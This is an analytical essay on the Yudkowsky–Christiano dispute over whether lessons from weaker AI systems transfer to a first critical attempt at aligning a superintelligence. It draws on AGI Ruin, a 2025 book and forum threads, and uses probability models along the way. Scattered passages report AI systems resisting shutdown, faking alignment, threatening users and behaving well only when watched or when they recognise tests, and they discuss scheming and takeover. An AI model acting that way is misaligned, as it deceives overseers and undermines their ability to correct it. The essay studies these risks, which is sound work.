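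In the same passage Yudkowsky denies making "a much stronger claim", namely that alignment is impossible in principle. Someone could think alignment is possible in principle and still think experiments on weak systems are worthless, so he has not denied the uselessness claim, and the passage does not help him against Christiano.

### Other uses of "first try"

The suspect phrase turns up in several forms across *AGI Ruin*.

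| Place in *AGI Ruin* | Wording | Claim that Yudkowsky makes there |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | "first critical try" | Insufficiency: people will still have only fragile methods |
| Point 3 | "first critical try" | No-retries, with a concession about earlier learning |
| Point 4 | "first critical try" | Insufficiency: the threat would be grave even with unlimited time |
| Point 24 | "FIRST TRY at AGI" | Insufficiency: one kind of design is too complicated to get right |
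| Closing lines | "on your first try" | Insufficiency: many worlds with better research also die |

So the wording covers claims of different strength, but the stronger claim is that learning before the critical try is not enough. In most of these passages, Yudkowsky also gives a reason for that claim besides the lack of retries.

The wording changes most in point 24, where Yudkowsky omits "critical". He is discussing an AI system that would permanently act on what humanity would want after ideal reflection and would accept no correction. He says that human values are too complicated for people to build such a system on their "FIRST TRY at AGI". This differs from the first critical try, because a first AGI might be too weak to kill everyone, and people could then survive its failure. He probably meant the phrase as shorthand, since he assumes throughout the list that an AGI worth building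 would be dangerous. Even taken literally, the phrase does not imply that people can learn nothing from experiments with systems short of AGI.

In his closing lines, Yudkowsky imagines better worlds where half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. He thinks a lot of those worlds die anyway, but he also says that the worlds that survive have plans and started earlier, so he thinks preparation improves the odds. The progress he has in mind could be mostly theoretical, though. In the same place, he complains about people who respond to a possible future problem by waiting for experimental evidence and use the lack of it as an excuse for having no plan.

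Point 37 gives Christiano more support. Yudkowsky writes that young scientists often start out optimistic, ignore the old cynics, find that the problem is much harder than it looked, and become old cynics themselves. He cites the organisers of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, who hoped to make significant advances in AI over one summer. Their optimism did no great harm, and the field could learn from the mistake. He argues that if the first major failure kills everybody, nobody will live to become a cynic, so people should become cynical now.

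The argument is sound only if no major but survivable failure comes first. A series of smaller disasters with weaker AI systems could produce cynics in the ordinary way, and Yudkowsky had said in point 3 that people can gather information from such systems. He does write "if", and in point 13 he gives a reason why early failures might not reveal later problems, but he does not refer to that reason here. He moves from "nobody survives the final failure" to something like "nobody will have learned how hard this is", and a reader who remembered only this passage could reasonably think he held the uselessness claim.

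In point 26, Yudkowsky says that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill people does not "thereby" let them build a stronger one that isn't. He denies that detecting the danger is enough to remove it. This doesn't imply that detecting it is useless, though the point can be read that way.

### The 2025 book and its supplement

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out the book's condition about current techniques, which a LessWrong reviewer restored in *Book Review*. If people could learn nothing before the critical try, they could hardly hope to find better techniques, and there would be little reason to include the condition.

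Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the difficulty of the single attempt in Chapter 10, "A Cursed Problem". According to *Resources for Chapter 10*, part of the book's online supplement, the book covers what makes an engineering problem hard and what people can learn from hard problems in history. Its comparisons include space probes and nuclear reactors. Engineers can test a probe's parts on the ground for years, but they cannot retrieve it for repair after launch. Many probes still work, in good part because of those tests. The comparison therefore supports the no-retries claim and counts against the claim that earlier learning is useless.

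The supplement's longer discussion, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, argues that people must align an AI system before it is able to kill them or resist correction, and that the alignment must then hold under the different conditions that follow. On this account, people can test the alignment in part but never thoroughly.

Another supplementary answer, *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, contains Yudkowsky and Soares's clearest statement that studying weak AIs is not enough. "Researchers can figure out all sorts of details about weak AIs", they write, but many critical differences will unavoidably remain between systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough to be a point of no return. They say that dealing with all these differences in advance would be very challenging even for a mature science. They compare the present field to alchemy and call the hope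 of managing it now "wildly unrealistic".

They also say in this answer that their concerns do not depend on whether AI progress is fast or slow. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had offered fast capability gains as one reason problems might arrive all at once. By 2025 they still guessed that machine intelligence has thresholds, but they no longer relied on that guess. Their case rests on the differences between weak and powerful systems, however gradually developers get from one to the other. Christiano's hope that gradual training will make lessons transfer therefore directly challenges their case.

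One such difference is in incentives. In a comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a supporter recommended the discussion of before and after as the best statement of the argument. The supporter thought testing an AI system that could confidently take over was obviously different from testing a weaker one, because the stronger system has a reason to turn on people that the weaker one mostly lacks. The supporter accepted that a system with a poor chance of success might try anyway, which would give people a warning. But the supporter had little further argument for a critic who doubted that the conditions would be so different, and attributed the dispute to a "brute difference in intuition".

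The supplement also contains the slogan that best fits Christiano's charge. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that people "do not have the luxury of learning by trial and error". A few paragraphs earlier, they explain that by trial and error they mean resetting the world after its destruction and trying again a few dozen times. In that sense, the slogan is just the no-retries claim. Taken alone, it is false, because researchers learn by trial and error from AI systems all the time.

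Their submarine example shows how easily the slogan's meaning can shift. They write that modern military submarines rarely implode, but early ones often crashed, flooded or exploded, and people learned from that. They say alignment cannot mature in this way. But the early submarine accidents left everyone outside the crews alive to learn, and failures of weak AI systems also leave people alive to learn. Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that failures of weak systems differ too much from the fatal one to teach engineers what they need to know. The slogan omits this claim, though they argue for something like it on the same page.

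Their main argument there concerns the *Titan*, a submersible that OceanGate used to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. The company fitted its carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges to warn of a failure. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, told his managers that the design was unsafe and that monitoring was not enough when a hull could fail within milliseconds. The company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. A few more dives went well, but in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard.

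Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that warning signs are of little help without a theory to interpret them, and they think AI researchers lack one. Current systems sometimes try to kill their operators in controlled experiments, and nobody can yet tell how far the systems are playing a role. But the gauges on the *Titan* had recorded something important, and the company could have acted on it if it had had a good theory of carbon-fibre hulls. They also say that scientists in a mature field would compare their theories with observed data. Their argument is the insufficiency claim, that people cannot yet make good use of their observations.

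They then imagine that humanity kills itself with superintelligence and returns to the week before the disaster. They say experts would still not know what the AI had been thinking, though the experts might learn a little. If even a retry would help only a little, the lack of retries cannot be the whole difficulty. They now name the immaturity of the field as a separate obstacle, which usefully corrects the sentence about "practically all of the real lethality" in *AGI Ruin*.

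*Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* contains the passage least compatible with the uselessness claim. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the excuse that companies must build stronger AI systems to study alignment. They reply that existing systems already provide enough information "to occupy researchers for decades". They mention Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which threatened users, and laboratory systems that resisted shutdown or pretended to be aligned. Nobody fully understands why these systems behaved as they did, and Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers could learn from such cases about modern language models and about how intelligence works more generally.

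That argument is consistent with their wish for companies to stop, since someone can believe both that there are decades of valuable work to do on existing systems and that companies will not wait decades. A critic may still suspect them of praising experiments only when it is convenient, because the argument suits that wish and the same supplement contains the slogan about trial and error. They also regard the whole current approach to AI as a dead end for alignment, which limits how much they expect this work to achieve.

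A reviewer for Lawfare thought Yudkowsky and Soares's book had left its central thesis unproven, and listed what will happen before the first superhuman AI system among the open questions. That criticism fits these texts better than a charge of equivocation does, because Yudkowsky and Soares state a view about the period before the critical try, and the reviewer wanted more proof of it.

### Whether anyone stated the uselessness claim

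The uselessness claim does not appear outright in the 2016 reply, *AGI Ruin*, or the 2025 supplementary answers. These are a small part of what proponents have said, and Yudkowsky may have stated the claim plainly in one of his many forum comments, social media posts or interviews.

The milder accusation, that Yudkowsky's emphasis misleads, has better support. In point 3, the concession takes up half a sentence and the claim about lethality most of a long paragraph. In the supplement, the answer on early warnings ends with the slogan about trial and error, while the statement that researchers can learn about weak systems is on a different page. People tend to remember slogans and closing lines, so someone who had read him for years could sincerely recall him denying that experiments teach anything.

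## The reply that critics confuse learning something with learning enough

On 4 May 2026, almost four years after *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a long reply to people who think he sees no use in learning from weaker AI systems. It opens with two space probes and a line of forts, projects that people had spent years preparing and that each ended in a failure nobody could undo. Yudkowsky argues that preparation can help a great deal and still fall short, and that when he says it is not enough, his critics take him to mean that it does nothing.

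The "curse" in the title comes from Murphy's law, the saying that whatever can go wrong will. Yudkowsky calls any feature of a project a curse if it makes mistakes more likely or harder to fix. A machine that nobody can reach has the curse of inaccessibility, and one that differs from its predecessors has the curse of novelty. A project has the curse of ruin if a bad enough failure would end it. The no-retries claim is about ruin, while doubts about transfer are mostly about novelty.

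### Two probes and a line of forts

NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years before its battery began to fail. Its designers had foreseen that they might have to repair it remotely, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 controllers sent an update to stop the battery from draining too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions, including any that might have undone the mistake. Engineers tried to guess where the antenna pointed but never regained contact.

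Yudkowsky concludes that a means of repair does not make a distant probe accessible, just as wings do not make an aeroplane weightless. Suppose a probe develops a hundred faults, each fatal unless fixed, and engineers have a 99 per cent chance of fixing each one. The probability that the probe survives them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. That is far better than with no radio link, when the first fault would be fatal, but the probe will still probably be lost.

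The AI counterpart would be a plan to switch on a powerful system and correct its faults afterwards. The loss of Viking 1 is a fair warning about such plans, but it is less relevant to Christiano's charge, which concerns what people learn before the critical try. One reader of the essay asked why tests on a replica on Earth had not caught the error. Another answered that the controllers were short of time, because the battery would never recover if it drained completely. If a replica test would have caught the error, the lander's loss is partly an argument for more testing beforehand.

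Mars Observer bears more directly on the dispute. NASA launched this $813 million probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted.

Yudkowsky says that NASA's engineers had learned from earlier probes and could test in conditions meant to resemble space. They also knew the relevant laws of physics exactly, for practical purposes, and thought hard about what might go wrong. But no test on Earth would have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity. He says that the earlier learning helped, and that the mission would have failed much sooner without it, but that "humanity had not learned enough" to get this new and different probe to its destination.

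However, one lost probe is weak evidence about the odds. If *q*, the chance of success after all the preparation, had been 90 per cent, NASA would still have lost one such mission in ten on average. Yudkowsky himself says that NASA's engineers use methods that succeed more often than not.

France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along most of its borders, in 1929. Yudkowsky thinks the forts would easily have won the defensive battles of the First World War. French commanders left a gap at the heavily forested Ardennes because they calculated that an invader would need at least three days to cross it, and more probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed it quickly, with aircraft protecting them from French bombers, and France fell.

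Experience seems to have done some harm here. According to Yudkowsky, part of the trouble was that French generals had drawn confident but false lessons from the previous war. If lessons can mislead, *q* could even be lower than *p*, the chance of success without any earlier trials. The uselessness claim, that *q* equals *p*, doesn't cover that possibility. But Yudkowsky doesn't say that France would have done better with no experience at all, so he doesn't claim that *q* was lower.

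He also mentions that French leaders ignored war games suggesting that Germany might attack through the Ardennes. A harmless rehearsal had therefore pointed to the weak spot. This fits Christiano's view at least as well as Yudkowsky's, since Christiano thinks the lack of a retry is mostly a problem for institutions.

Some readers disputed the history. One, relying on the historian Bret Devereaux and others, wrote that France built the Line to steer a German attack into Belgium, where the two armies could fight a single decisive battle. On this account, the forts worked as intended, but the French army lost the battle. The reader did not think this ruined Yudkowsky's argument. It does not affect the no-retries claim, since France had no second chance either way, but it makes the Line a weaker example of a lesson that failed to carry over. Another commenter pointed out that the German attack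 succeeded even though it was equally unrepeatable.

Yudkowsky chose all three cases because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often preparation falls short. Viking 1 could serve as a counterexample, because NASA had to land it without a retry and succeeded. But answering Christiano takes only one good example. What happened to Mars Observer shows how a person might value everything NASA had learned and still call it insufficient.

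### "Zero things"

Yudkowsky complains that people distort his warning into a prediction that a superintelligence would win instantly after a sudden leap in ability, or into advice that "humanity should attempt to learn zero things by looking at earlier AIs" and rely wholly on theory. A similar caricature is that he wants people to get everything right from pure mathematics, and he writes in a footnote that he has never said anything like it.

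Christiano wrote about what people *can* learn from experiments, whereas the caricature Yudkowsky rejects is about what they *should* try to learn. Someone might expect an experiment to be highly informative and still advise against it because it is dangerous or speeds up AI development. So when Yudkowsky denies giving such advice, he does not strictly deny the claim that people can't learn from experiments. His remarks on Mars Observer are better evidence that he rejects that claim, since he compares the probe to AI and insists that the earlier learning helped.

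Yudkowsky neither quotes nor cites a critic who holds the caricature. The objections in the essay come from imagined speakers, including a French official of 1929 who boasts that his soldiers will get "lots of tries" at killing Germans. Christiano also gave no citation for his charge in 2022. Habryka's four quotations supply some of the missing evidence, but he picked them himself, and nothing in the essay shows that Yudkowsky had those four people in mind.

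Yudkowsky attributes the misreading mainly to motive. He blames AI companies, some AI professionals and groups that received money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He thinks they cannot let themselves hear the warning because it is "so devastating to their position". If they did, they would have to argue that the step from today's AI systems to a superintelligence is smaller than the step from NASA's test chambers into space, and he thinks few people would believe them. He reports that congressional staff and national security professionals often understand him immediately.

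Whether a reading is accurate doesn't depend on the critics' motives, and Yudkowsky's psychological explanation fits the known critics badly. He says that his opponents cannot repeat back the idea they are disputing, but Christiano had repeated it in one line and agreed with it. One commenter who otherwise sided with Yudkowsky thought that most of the people on Habryka's list obviously understood the idea, and rejected the explanation if he meant it to apply to them.

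A commenter suggested a more innocent explanation: some of the confusion might come from other meanings of "one-shot", since many of the people Yudkowsky complains about work in machine learning. In that field, "one-shot" learning means picking up a task from a single example. In recent slang, an experience that transforms someone has "oneshotted" that person.

Even a sympathetic reader who had finished the essay confused two ideas, so at least some of the misreading has nothing to do with motive. The reader suggested that Yudkowsky was treating AI differently from an asteroid because early evidence about AI would be worth very little. Yudkowsky emphatically disagreed. He explained that the Maginot Line differs from ordinary police work because a country that falls does not get to try again, not because war changes quickly. The reader then admitted to having briefly thought that "one-shotness"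 included being unable to practise beforehand, because Yudkowsky had spent so much of the essay rebutting people who hoped to practise.

Yudkowsky suggests using the term "Irretrievability Problem" with people who misunderstand "oneshotness", though he had not yet tried it. The new name contains neither "first" nor "try", so a listener is less likely to think it rules out rehearsals. One commenter went further and argued that irretrievability and the shift from safe to dangerous conditions "should be argued independently". Separating them would have prevented much of the quarrel, because Christiano accepts irretrievability and disputes how much damage the shift does.

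### Paying the rent

One commenter thought Christiano had misread Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had always asked whether people would learn *enough*, the commenter said, but Christiano responded as if he had asked whether they would learn *anything*. The commenter compared this to Alice asking whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to pay this month's rent, and Bob complaining that she is downplaying how earning money helps to pay rent. Alice already knows that money helps, and Bob hasn't answered whether they will earn enough.

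Suppose the rent is £1,000 and Alice expects to sell £600 worth of paintings. Bob's general remark about money gives her no reason to change her mind. But if she has forgotten a café that always buys two paintings for £250 each, her estimate is too low, and "downplaying" would be a fair word for her mistake. The analogy therefore works against Christiano's sentence but much less well against Marks, who had only accused Yudkowsky of downplaying trial and error, which is like telling Alice that she has left out the café.

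Habryka resisted this defence of Marks, arguing that the phrase "first critical try" does not downplay trial and error, since NASA's success still depends heavily on it even though nobody can repeat a launch. This is right about the phrase but does not answer Marks, who was also describing the argument Yudkowsky had built around it. That argument could use the phrase accurately and still give the wrong weight to what comes before the launch.

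The rent analogy also makes "enough" sound like a known sum, but nobody knows how much people have to learn before a critical try. Suppose the rent could be any amount up to £1,000, with all amounts equally likely. Sales of £600 would then have a 60 per cent chance of covering it, and each further £100 would add ten percentage points. Alice could expect to fall short and still have good reason to paint as fast as she can.

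Another commenter made the same point, arguing that it is consistent to think both that experiments are incredibly valuable and that the ones people will actually run won't be enough to solve alignment. The commenter was sure that Yudkowsky believes both, because the value of experiments is too obvious for him to deny. On this view, the real disagreement is over whether the lack of a retry makes disaster very likely, say more than 80 per cent, despite those experiments.

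"Incredibly valuable" probably overstates what Yudkowsky thinks. A critic in the same thread summarised his view as being that good theory would help a lot and that trial and error without theory would not help much. Habryka answered that Yudkowsky might or might not believe this, but that the essay was about something else. Yudkowsky's published remarks are closer to the critic's summary, since he holds that experiments teach something but rarely suggests that they teach much.

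A commenter who follows research on forecasting readily accepted that Yudkowsky does not deny all learning, but still found his pessimism unpersuasive. The commenter argued that nothing is truly unique, so people can usually learn from similar cases, and anyone who says that one future step differs crucially from all earlier ones must give an argument for it. The commenter allowed that Yudkowsky might have given one elsewhere. For a sceptic like this, distinguishing "anything" from "enough" clarifies the dispute but leaves open whether people can learn enough from earlier cases.

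### The text the critics had read

The four people on Habryka's list could not have been misreading an essay from 2026, as the participant who scored their passages against *AGI Ruin* pointed out. The participant also defended Christiano. Yudkowsky had introduced *AGI Ruin* as a poorly organised list of rants, and the participant argued that rants present straw-man versions of a view, so people who answer them will end up answering a straw man. The participant also noted that Yudkowsky does not say in point 3 that information from weaker systems would help to align a lethal one, and found his later passages about training and interpretability extremely negative. Having written rants himself, Yudkowsky should want readers to forgive a mild exaggeration.

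This defends Christiano's honesty well, but not his accuracy. He accused Yudkowsky of blurring the difference between learning a little and learning nothing, so he should have stated both claims carefully himself.

The counter-charge of straw-manning is therefore partly right about Christiano, who attributed the uselessness claim to Yudkowsky even though *AGI Ruin* contains only weaker claims. But Christiano's objection still applies to Yudkowsky's real position, because the feedback he expects from experiments would also count against the insufficiency claim. The counter-charge is wrong about Marks, who never attributed the uselessness claim to anyone.

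Another participant wrote that Yudkowsky often calls it a straw man when people paraphrase him "accurately if slightly uncharitably", which makes him difficult to argue with. As an example, the participant said that Yudkowsky surely believes people with more time could find a better understood and more predictable way to build AI. A defender replied that Yudkowsky had been complaining about a different claim, that he wants to prove AI systems safe by mathematics alone, and that people really do say this about him.

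The participant then cited a passage about mathematics from MIRI's website in 2021. Somebody, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that he had not written it and would have asked for its removal if it had still been online, because it expressed a true idea in the wrong words. The participant eventually admitted lumping AI pessimists in general together with a separate group who hope to build provably safe AI. The paraphrase was therefore less accurate than the participant had first thought, but Yudkowsky's own institute had helped cause the mistake, so it is hard to attribute to bad faith.

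That passage was the closest anyone came to posting a "receipt", but it came from an institute rather than Yudkowsky, and it was about mathematics rather than learning from weaker systems. When a LessWrong curator featured the essay, the thread had more than a hundred comments, and nobody had quoted Yudkowsky himself making the uselessness claim.

On the evidence in the thread, Christiano's charge therefore fails its first requirement, because nobody has shown that Yudkowsky ever made the bold claim. The essay is not a retreat from that claim either, because in it Yudkowsky only repeats at greater length a concession he had made before Christiano objected.

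### "Very hard to learn much"

The revised charge is harder to dismiss. It is that Yudkowsky slides from the no-retries claim to the claim that it is "very hard to learn much" beforehand. The commenter who made it had at first seen nothing unfair in any of the four quotations, and is evidently the "Ryan" whom Marks credits with calling the dispute quantitative.

Yudkowsky certainly makes both of these claims, so the accuser no longer has to show that he makes the bolder one. The remaining question is whether he uses a single phrase to hide a switch from one to the other.

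People can agree to the phrase "first critical try" and mean different things by it. In the thread, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, defined a try as "critical" if failure would be unacceptable, and as "first" to the extent that earlier tries were importantly different. The first rocket to reach orbit was a first try, but the eleventh launch of an identical capsule to the International Space Station hardly is one, even if the astronauts are new. On Kokotajlo's definition, anyone who agrees that people face a first critical try has already agreed that lessons from earlier systems will transfer imperfectly. Christiano, who agreed to the phrase in 2022, plainly meant to concede only that there is no retry.

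Yudkowsky's usage in 2026 is mostly narrower than Kokotajlo's, as his answer about police work shows. But in one passage he comes close to the slip that Ryan describes. He writes that nobody in history has done anything like aligning a superintelligence correctly on the "first outing". An imagined critic objects that people can practise on smaller AIs. Yudkowsky answers that an outing means the whole contest under full load, as the Second World War was for France, and that many things work under a light load but fail under a heavy one.

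The explanation removes the ambiguity, but the historical claim now needs more support. If a first real attempt can follow any amount of practice, then the Moon landing was a first real attempt that succeeded. Yudkowsky would reply that engineers understood rockets far better than anyone understands AI. That may be so, but then his argument depends on how poorly people understand AI and how much they can learn from tests under less demanding conditions, while the lack of a second real attempt only makes the consequences of being wrong worse.

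He argues for this further premise by saying that experiments everyone survives have to use AI systems that cannot kill everyone, and that a system that reasons well will know whether it can. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower may be the same person, but only the larger sum is worth stealing. He adds that NASA understood conditions in space far better than anyone understands the inside of a current AI system. He therefore answers the charge of equivocation properly, by stating the insufficiency claim explicitly and giving his reasons for it.

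Ryan still objected that the essay contains nothing that could pin down *how much* transfer to expect, which is the main point in dispute. The loan analogy shows that a test with small stakes can mislead. But a lender can also look at bank records, talk to former employers and raise the sum gradually, and the analogy gives no estimate of how much these steps would help. Yudkowsky mostly treats the question as settled. He calls the opposite view, that the step to superintelligence is a smaller change than the one Mars Observer went through, "so incredibly stupid" that it might sound stupid even to someone about to say it.

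He also overstates how much the no-retries claim proves. In the sentence where he calls it devastating, the only condition he adds is that the listener must have some slight idea why the engineering might be difficult. Habryka claimed much less for it in the thread, saying that people could admit there is only one critical try without "conceding any major kind of argument". Someone, probably Yudkowsky, replied that to a wise engineer the admission more or less does concede the major argument. Habryka still disagreed, writing that humanity sometimes gets things right on the first critical try and that he had no decisive answer to Christiano's reasons for hope.

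It would be unfair to join Habryka's modest defence to the bolder reply and call the result a motte-and-bailey, because two people were disagreeing in public about what follows from the same claim. Yudkowsky himself does not fall back on the modest claim when critics press him, and he defends the insufficiency claim throughout the essay. Ryan's charge holds up only as a complaint about emphasis: Yudkowsky attributes too much of the argument's force to the lack of a retry, when most of it comes from his low opinion of how well lessons transfer.

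## Whether the no-retries claim can support the pessimistic conclusion

Without a retry, people cannot correct a fatal mistake. The odds of disaster also depend on how many fatal mistakes remain when people make the critical try. A hypothetical model helps to distinguish these two factors.

### Ten flaws and one try

Suppose an AI system could have any of ten fatal flaws, each with an independent chance *f* of remaining after all testing and repair. The critical try succeeds only if none remains, so the chance of success after experiments, *q* in the earlier notation, is (1 − *f*)¹⁰. Without any testing, *f* is 50 per cent, as it was for the parachute.

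The last column of the table shows what would happen if people could survive two failures, assuming that each failure reveals one flaw and that they repair it. They would then succeed within three tries if no more than two flaws remained at the first try.

| Chance that each flaw remains (*f*) | Claim that fits | Success with one try | Success with two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Uselessness claim: testing changed nothing | 0.1% | 5% |
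| 10% | Insufficiency claim: testing helped, but failure is still likely | 35% | 93% |
| 1% | Neither: testing taught enough | 90% | Over 99.9% |

The no-retries claim is true in every row of the third column, where the chance of success ranges from almost nothing to 90 per cent. We therefore can't use the claim to work out which row describes the real world.

It does set a demanding standard. To have an even chance of success with one try, people have to get *f* below about 7 per cent, which means removing about 87 per cent of the flaws. With two retries, removing about half would be enough. Lacking a retry matters most in the middle row, where it turns a likely success into a likely failure. In the top row, two more tries barely help, because five flaws remain on average.

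The odds of success can improve a lot even when each project gets only one try, as happened with cubesats, small satellites built from ready-made parts. In the thread under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a former aerospace engineer wrote that about half of the early cubesats never made contact or went silent within days. Later the share fell to about 20 per cent. Nobody could repeat a launch in either period, but companies had begun to fly many copies of one design, and newcomers could buy parts that had already worked in space. The engineer regarded those earlier flights as retries in effect. AI developers cannot learn from earlier failures in this way if the systems in question kill everyone when they fail.

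Independence is the model's least realistic assumption. If all ten flaws came from a single misunderstanding and always had the same outcome, an *f* of 10 per cent would give a 90 per cent chance of success instead of 35 per cent. So correlation can improve the odds, but it also makes test results less reassuring. An AI system could pass ten tests only because it recognised them as tests, and the testers would count one piece of evidence as ten.

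The number of flaws is just as arbitrary. With a hundred flaws and the same *f*, the chance of success falls to about 0.003 per cent, even without any new evidence about AI. Yudkowsky himself calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, raised it against the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had divided the path to catastrophe into five stages, multiplied their probabilities and arrived at 2.6 per cent. Harms objected that people tend to give each stage a middling probability, overlook other routes to the same result and fail to revise the later stages after assuming the earlier ones. All three objections also apply to a long list of things that must go right. For example, a flaw on the list might not be fatal, because monitoring might stop the system before it kills anyone.

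The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, but he does not base it on the no-retries claim alone. In the thread, he roughly estimated a two-thirds chance of success if the only difficulties were a single first critical try and people's usual optimism about their own projects. He expects several such tries, however, because each generation of AI will build the next. Two tries, each with an independent one-in-three risk of failure, would already raise the overall risk to 56 per cent. After adding poor understanding of AI, secrecy and, above all, competition between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent if the companies carry out their current plans.

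### What could keep the flaws in place

The pessimist therefore needs bridging premises to show that *f* will stay high. Yudkowsky offers one about where careful engineering has to start. He imagines asking an aerospace engineer to make a contagious virus that stops ageing, using the methods that get probes to Mars. The engineer refuses, because those methods start from an idea that science strongly implies would work, and nobody has such an idea for the virus. Yudkowsky thinks people understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside language models. An opponent could answer that craftsmen have often made things work without understanding them. Yudkowsky accepts that early metallurgists recorded which recipes produced good alloys without being able to predict the crystal structure. But they could throw away a bad alloy and try another, so their success is weak evidence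 that a critical try would work without such understanding.

Another premise is that conditions will change between the safe systems and the lethal one. Kokotajlo notes that developers typically test several improvements at small scale, combine them, scale up the result and then find out what it can do. A system running a whole research programme would also encounter many more ideas and arguments than it did in testing, and its goals might change as a result. He compares this to running a car in a workshop for a day and then driving it for ten years through Texas dust and Canadian snow.

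In response to a similar argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Bentham's Bulldog objected that developers can foresee new conditions and train AI systems for them, whereas evolution could not prepare people for contraception. Harms agreed that this is an important difference and a source of some hope, though he doesn't see the companies doing it. He also doubted that anyone would think to train for technologies that do not exist yet. His example is a digital copy of a human mind that alters itself until all it wants to do is accounting. Current training includes practically nothing about how to treat such a being. This shows that developers will miss things, but only fatal gaps count in the model, and a system could handle this case badly without killing everyone.

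A third premise is that an AI system may behave well as long as it cannot win. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a borrower who returns ten dollars but might steal a billion, and with philosophers who choose a city's dictator by watching how a boy behaves when he knows they are watching. Kokotajlo uses an example from engineering. A crash-test dummy of the right weight can stand in for an astronaut because the rocket flies the same way with either. He asks the reader to imagine instead flight software with a variable that records whether the flight is a test. Much of the software depends on this variable, and the engineers cannot read the code.

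The main objection is that this premise covers only one kind of failure. A commenter argued that the pessimistic conclusion depends entirely on how likely a misaligned system is to be a schemer, meaning one that hides its aims in order to seize power. A system might instead cheat on its tasks or apply a lesson clumsily in new situations, and people could survive and correct such failures. If only five of the ten flaws in the model involved scheming and the others were survivable, an *f* of 10 per cent would give a 59 per cent chance of success.

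People do not always learn the right lesson from survivable failures, though. Another commenter imagined a series of feeble takeover attempts that companies treat as security breaches. The companies improve their security, the problem seems to disappear, and people conclude that misaligned AI cannot do much harm. Meanwhile, later AI systems learn from the failed attempts.

Some problems may also appear only at high capability, as Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin*. A commenter compared this to the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Anyone worried about a bomb of a certain size gains nothing by first safely testing one a tenth as large, then one twice that size. The comparison is partly sound, because a smaller bomb may be safe for a reason that does not apply to the larger one. But physicists could measure how quickly the air loses heat after a small explosion and use a theory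 to predict what a larger one would do. Similarly, whether gradual testing helps with AI depends on whether researchers can measure something in weak systems that predicts what strong ones will do.

The remaining premise is that people will have too little time to use what they learn. Kokotajlo doubts that a company about to make very rapid progress would pause for a year to test its systems, or that it would willingly pause for even a month. In several of his group's war games, mildly superhuman AI systems warned their chief executives that they could not reliably align the next model, and the executives overruled them because rivals would not wait.

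One reader questioned this premise by returning to the Maginot Line. France could not have rebuilt its forts between one German battalion's arrival and the next, but an AI disaster might unfold slowly enough for governments to ban the training of new frontier models partway through. Another commenter wrote more generally that control fails when a system drifts off course faster than someone can notice and correct it. Both speeds are uncertain for AI, and people can change at least one of them. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of doom is below 80 per cent because governments might agree on rules that remove much of the pressure. A shortage of time is therefore a good reason to expect failure if the race continues, but it doesn't show that alignment would fail with more time.

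### Aligning one generation at a time

Some critics think people can avoid most of these difficulties because they never have to align a superintelligence themselves. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, people only need a trustworthy AI system about as capable as a human researcher. That system would align a slightly stronger successor, which would align the next one, and so on. No system would have to align one far smarter than itself, and stronger systems could put more work into checking their successors.

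The first system would not have to be safe with unlimited power. In one version of the plan, developers train it to follow instructions on research tasks that would take an expert twelve months and that they can still check. They then ask it to produce a system they can trust with twenty-four-month tasks. It could supervise this successor by running many copies of itself, or by setting historical forecasting questions whose answers it can see but the successor cannot. After many rounds, the latest systems might follow instructions in far more situations than the first one did.

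A critic in the comments asked how much alignment would be lost at each step. If alignment has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each step, it has an 82 per cent chance of surviving ten steps and less than a 50 per cent chance of surviving thirty-five. The 98 per cent figure was only an illustration, and the plan's supporters expect the losses to shrink as better aligned systems build better aligned successors.

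A commenter under *Irretrievability* pointed out that, if failures are independent and the generations never stop, survival requires each generation's risk to fall faster than 1/*n*. With risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on up to 1/*N*, the chance of surviving them all is 1/*N*, which goes to zero as *N* grows. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance never falls below one half. Alternatively, some generation might find a method that works for all later ones, which Kokotajlo expects to happen if people survive that long.

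The critic also objects to the links themselves. The chain needs an aligned first system, and a system that is too weak to be dangerous may not be aligned. New problems may also differ in kind from old ones. For example, an overseer that has learned not to make up facts is not much better at dealing with flattery. In computer security, engineers keep fixing vulnerabilities, but new features keep introducing others. The answer to the first objection was that a system trained on one-year research tasks would only have to keep following instructions on similar tasks, which is a much smaller change than suddenly controlling an army. It might still scheme, but *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* treats this as an open question and concludes that the arguments are compatible with a chance of takeover anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent.

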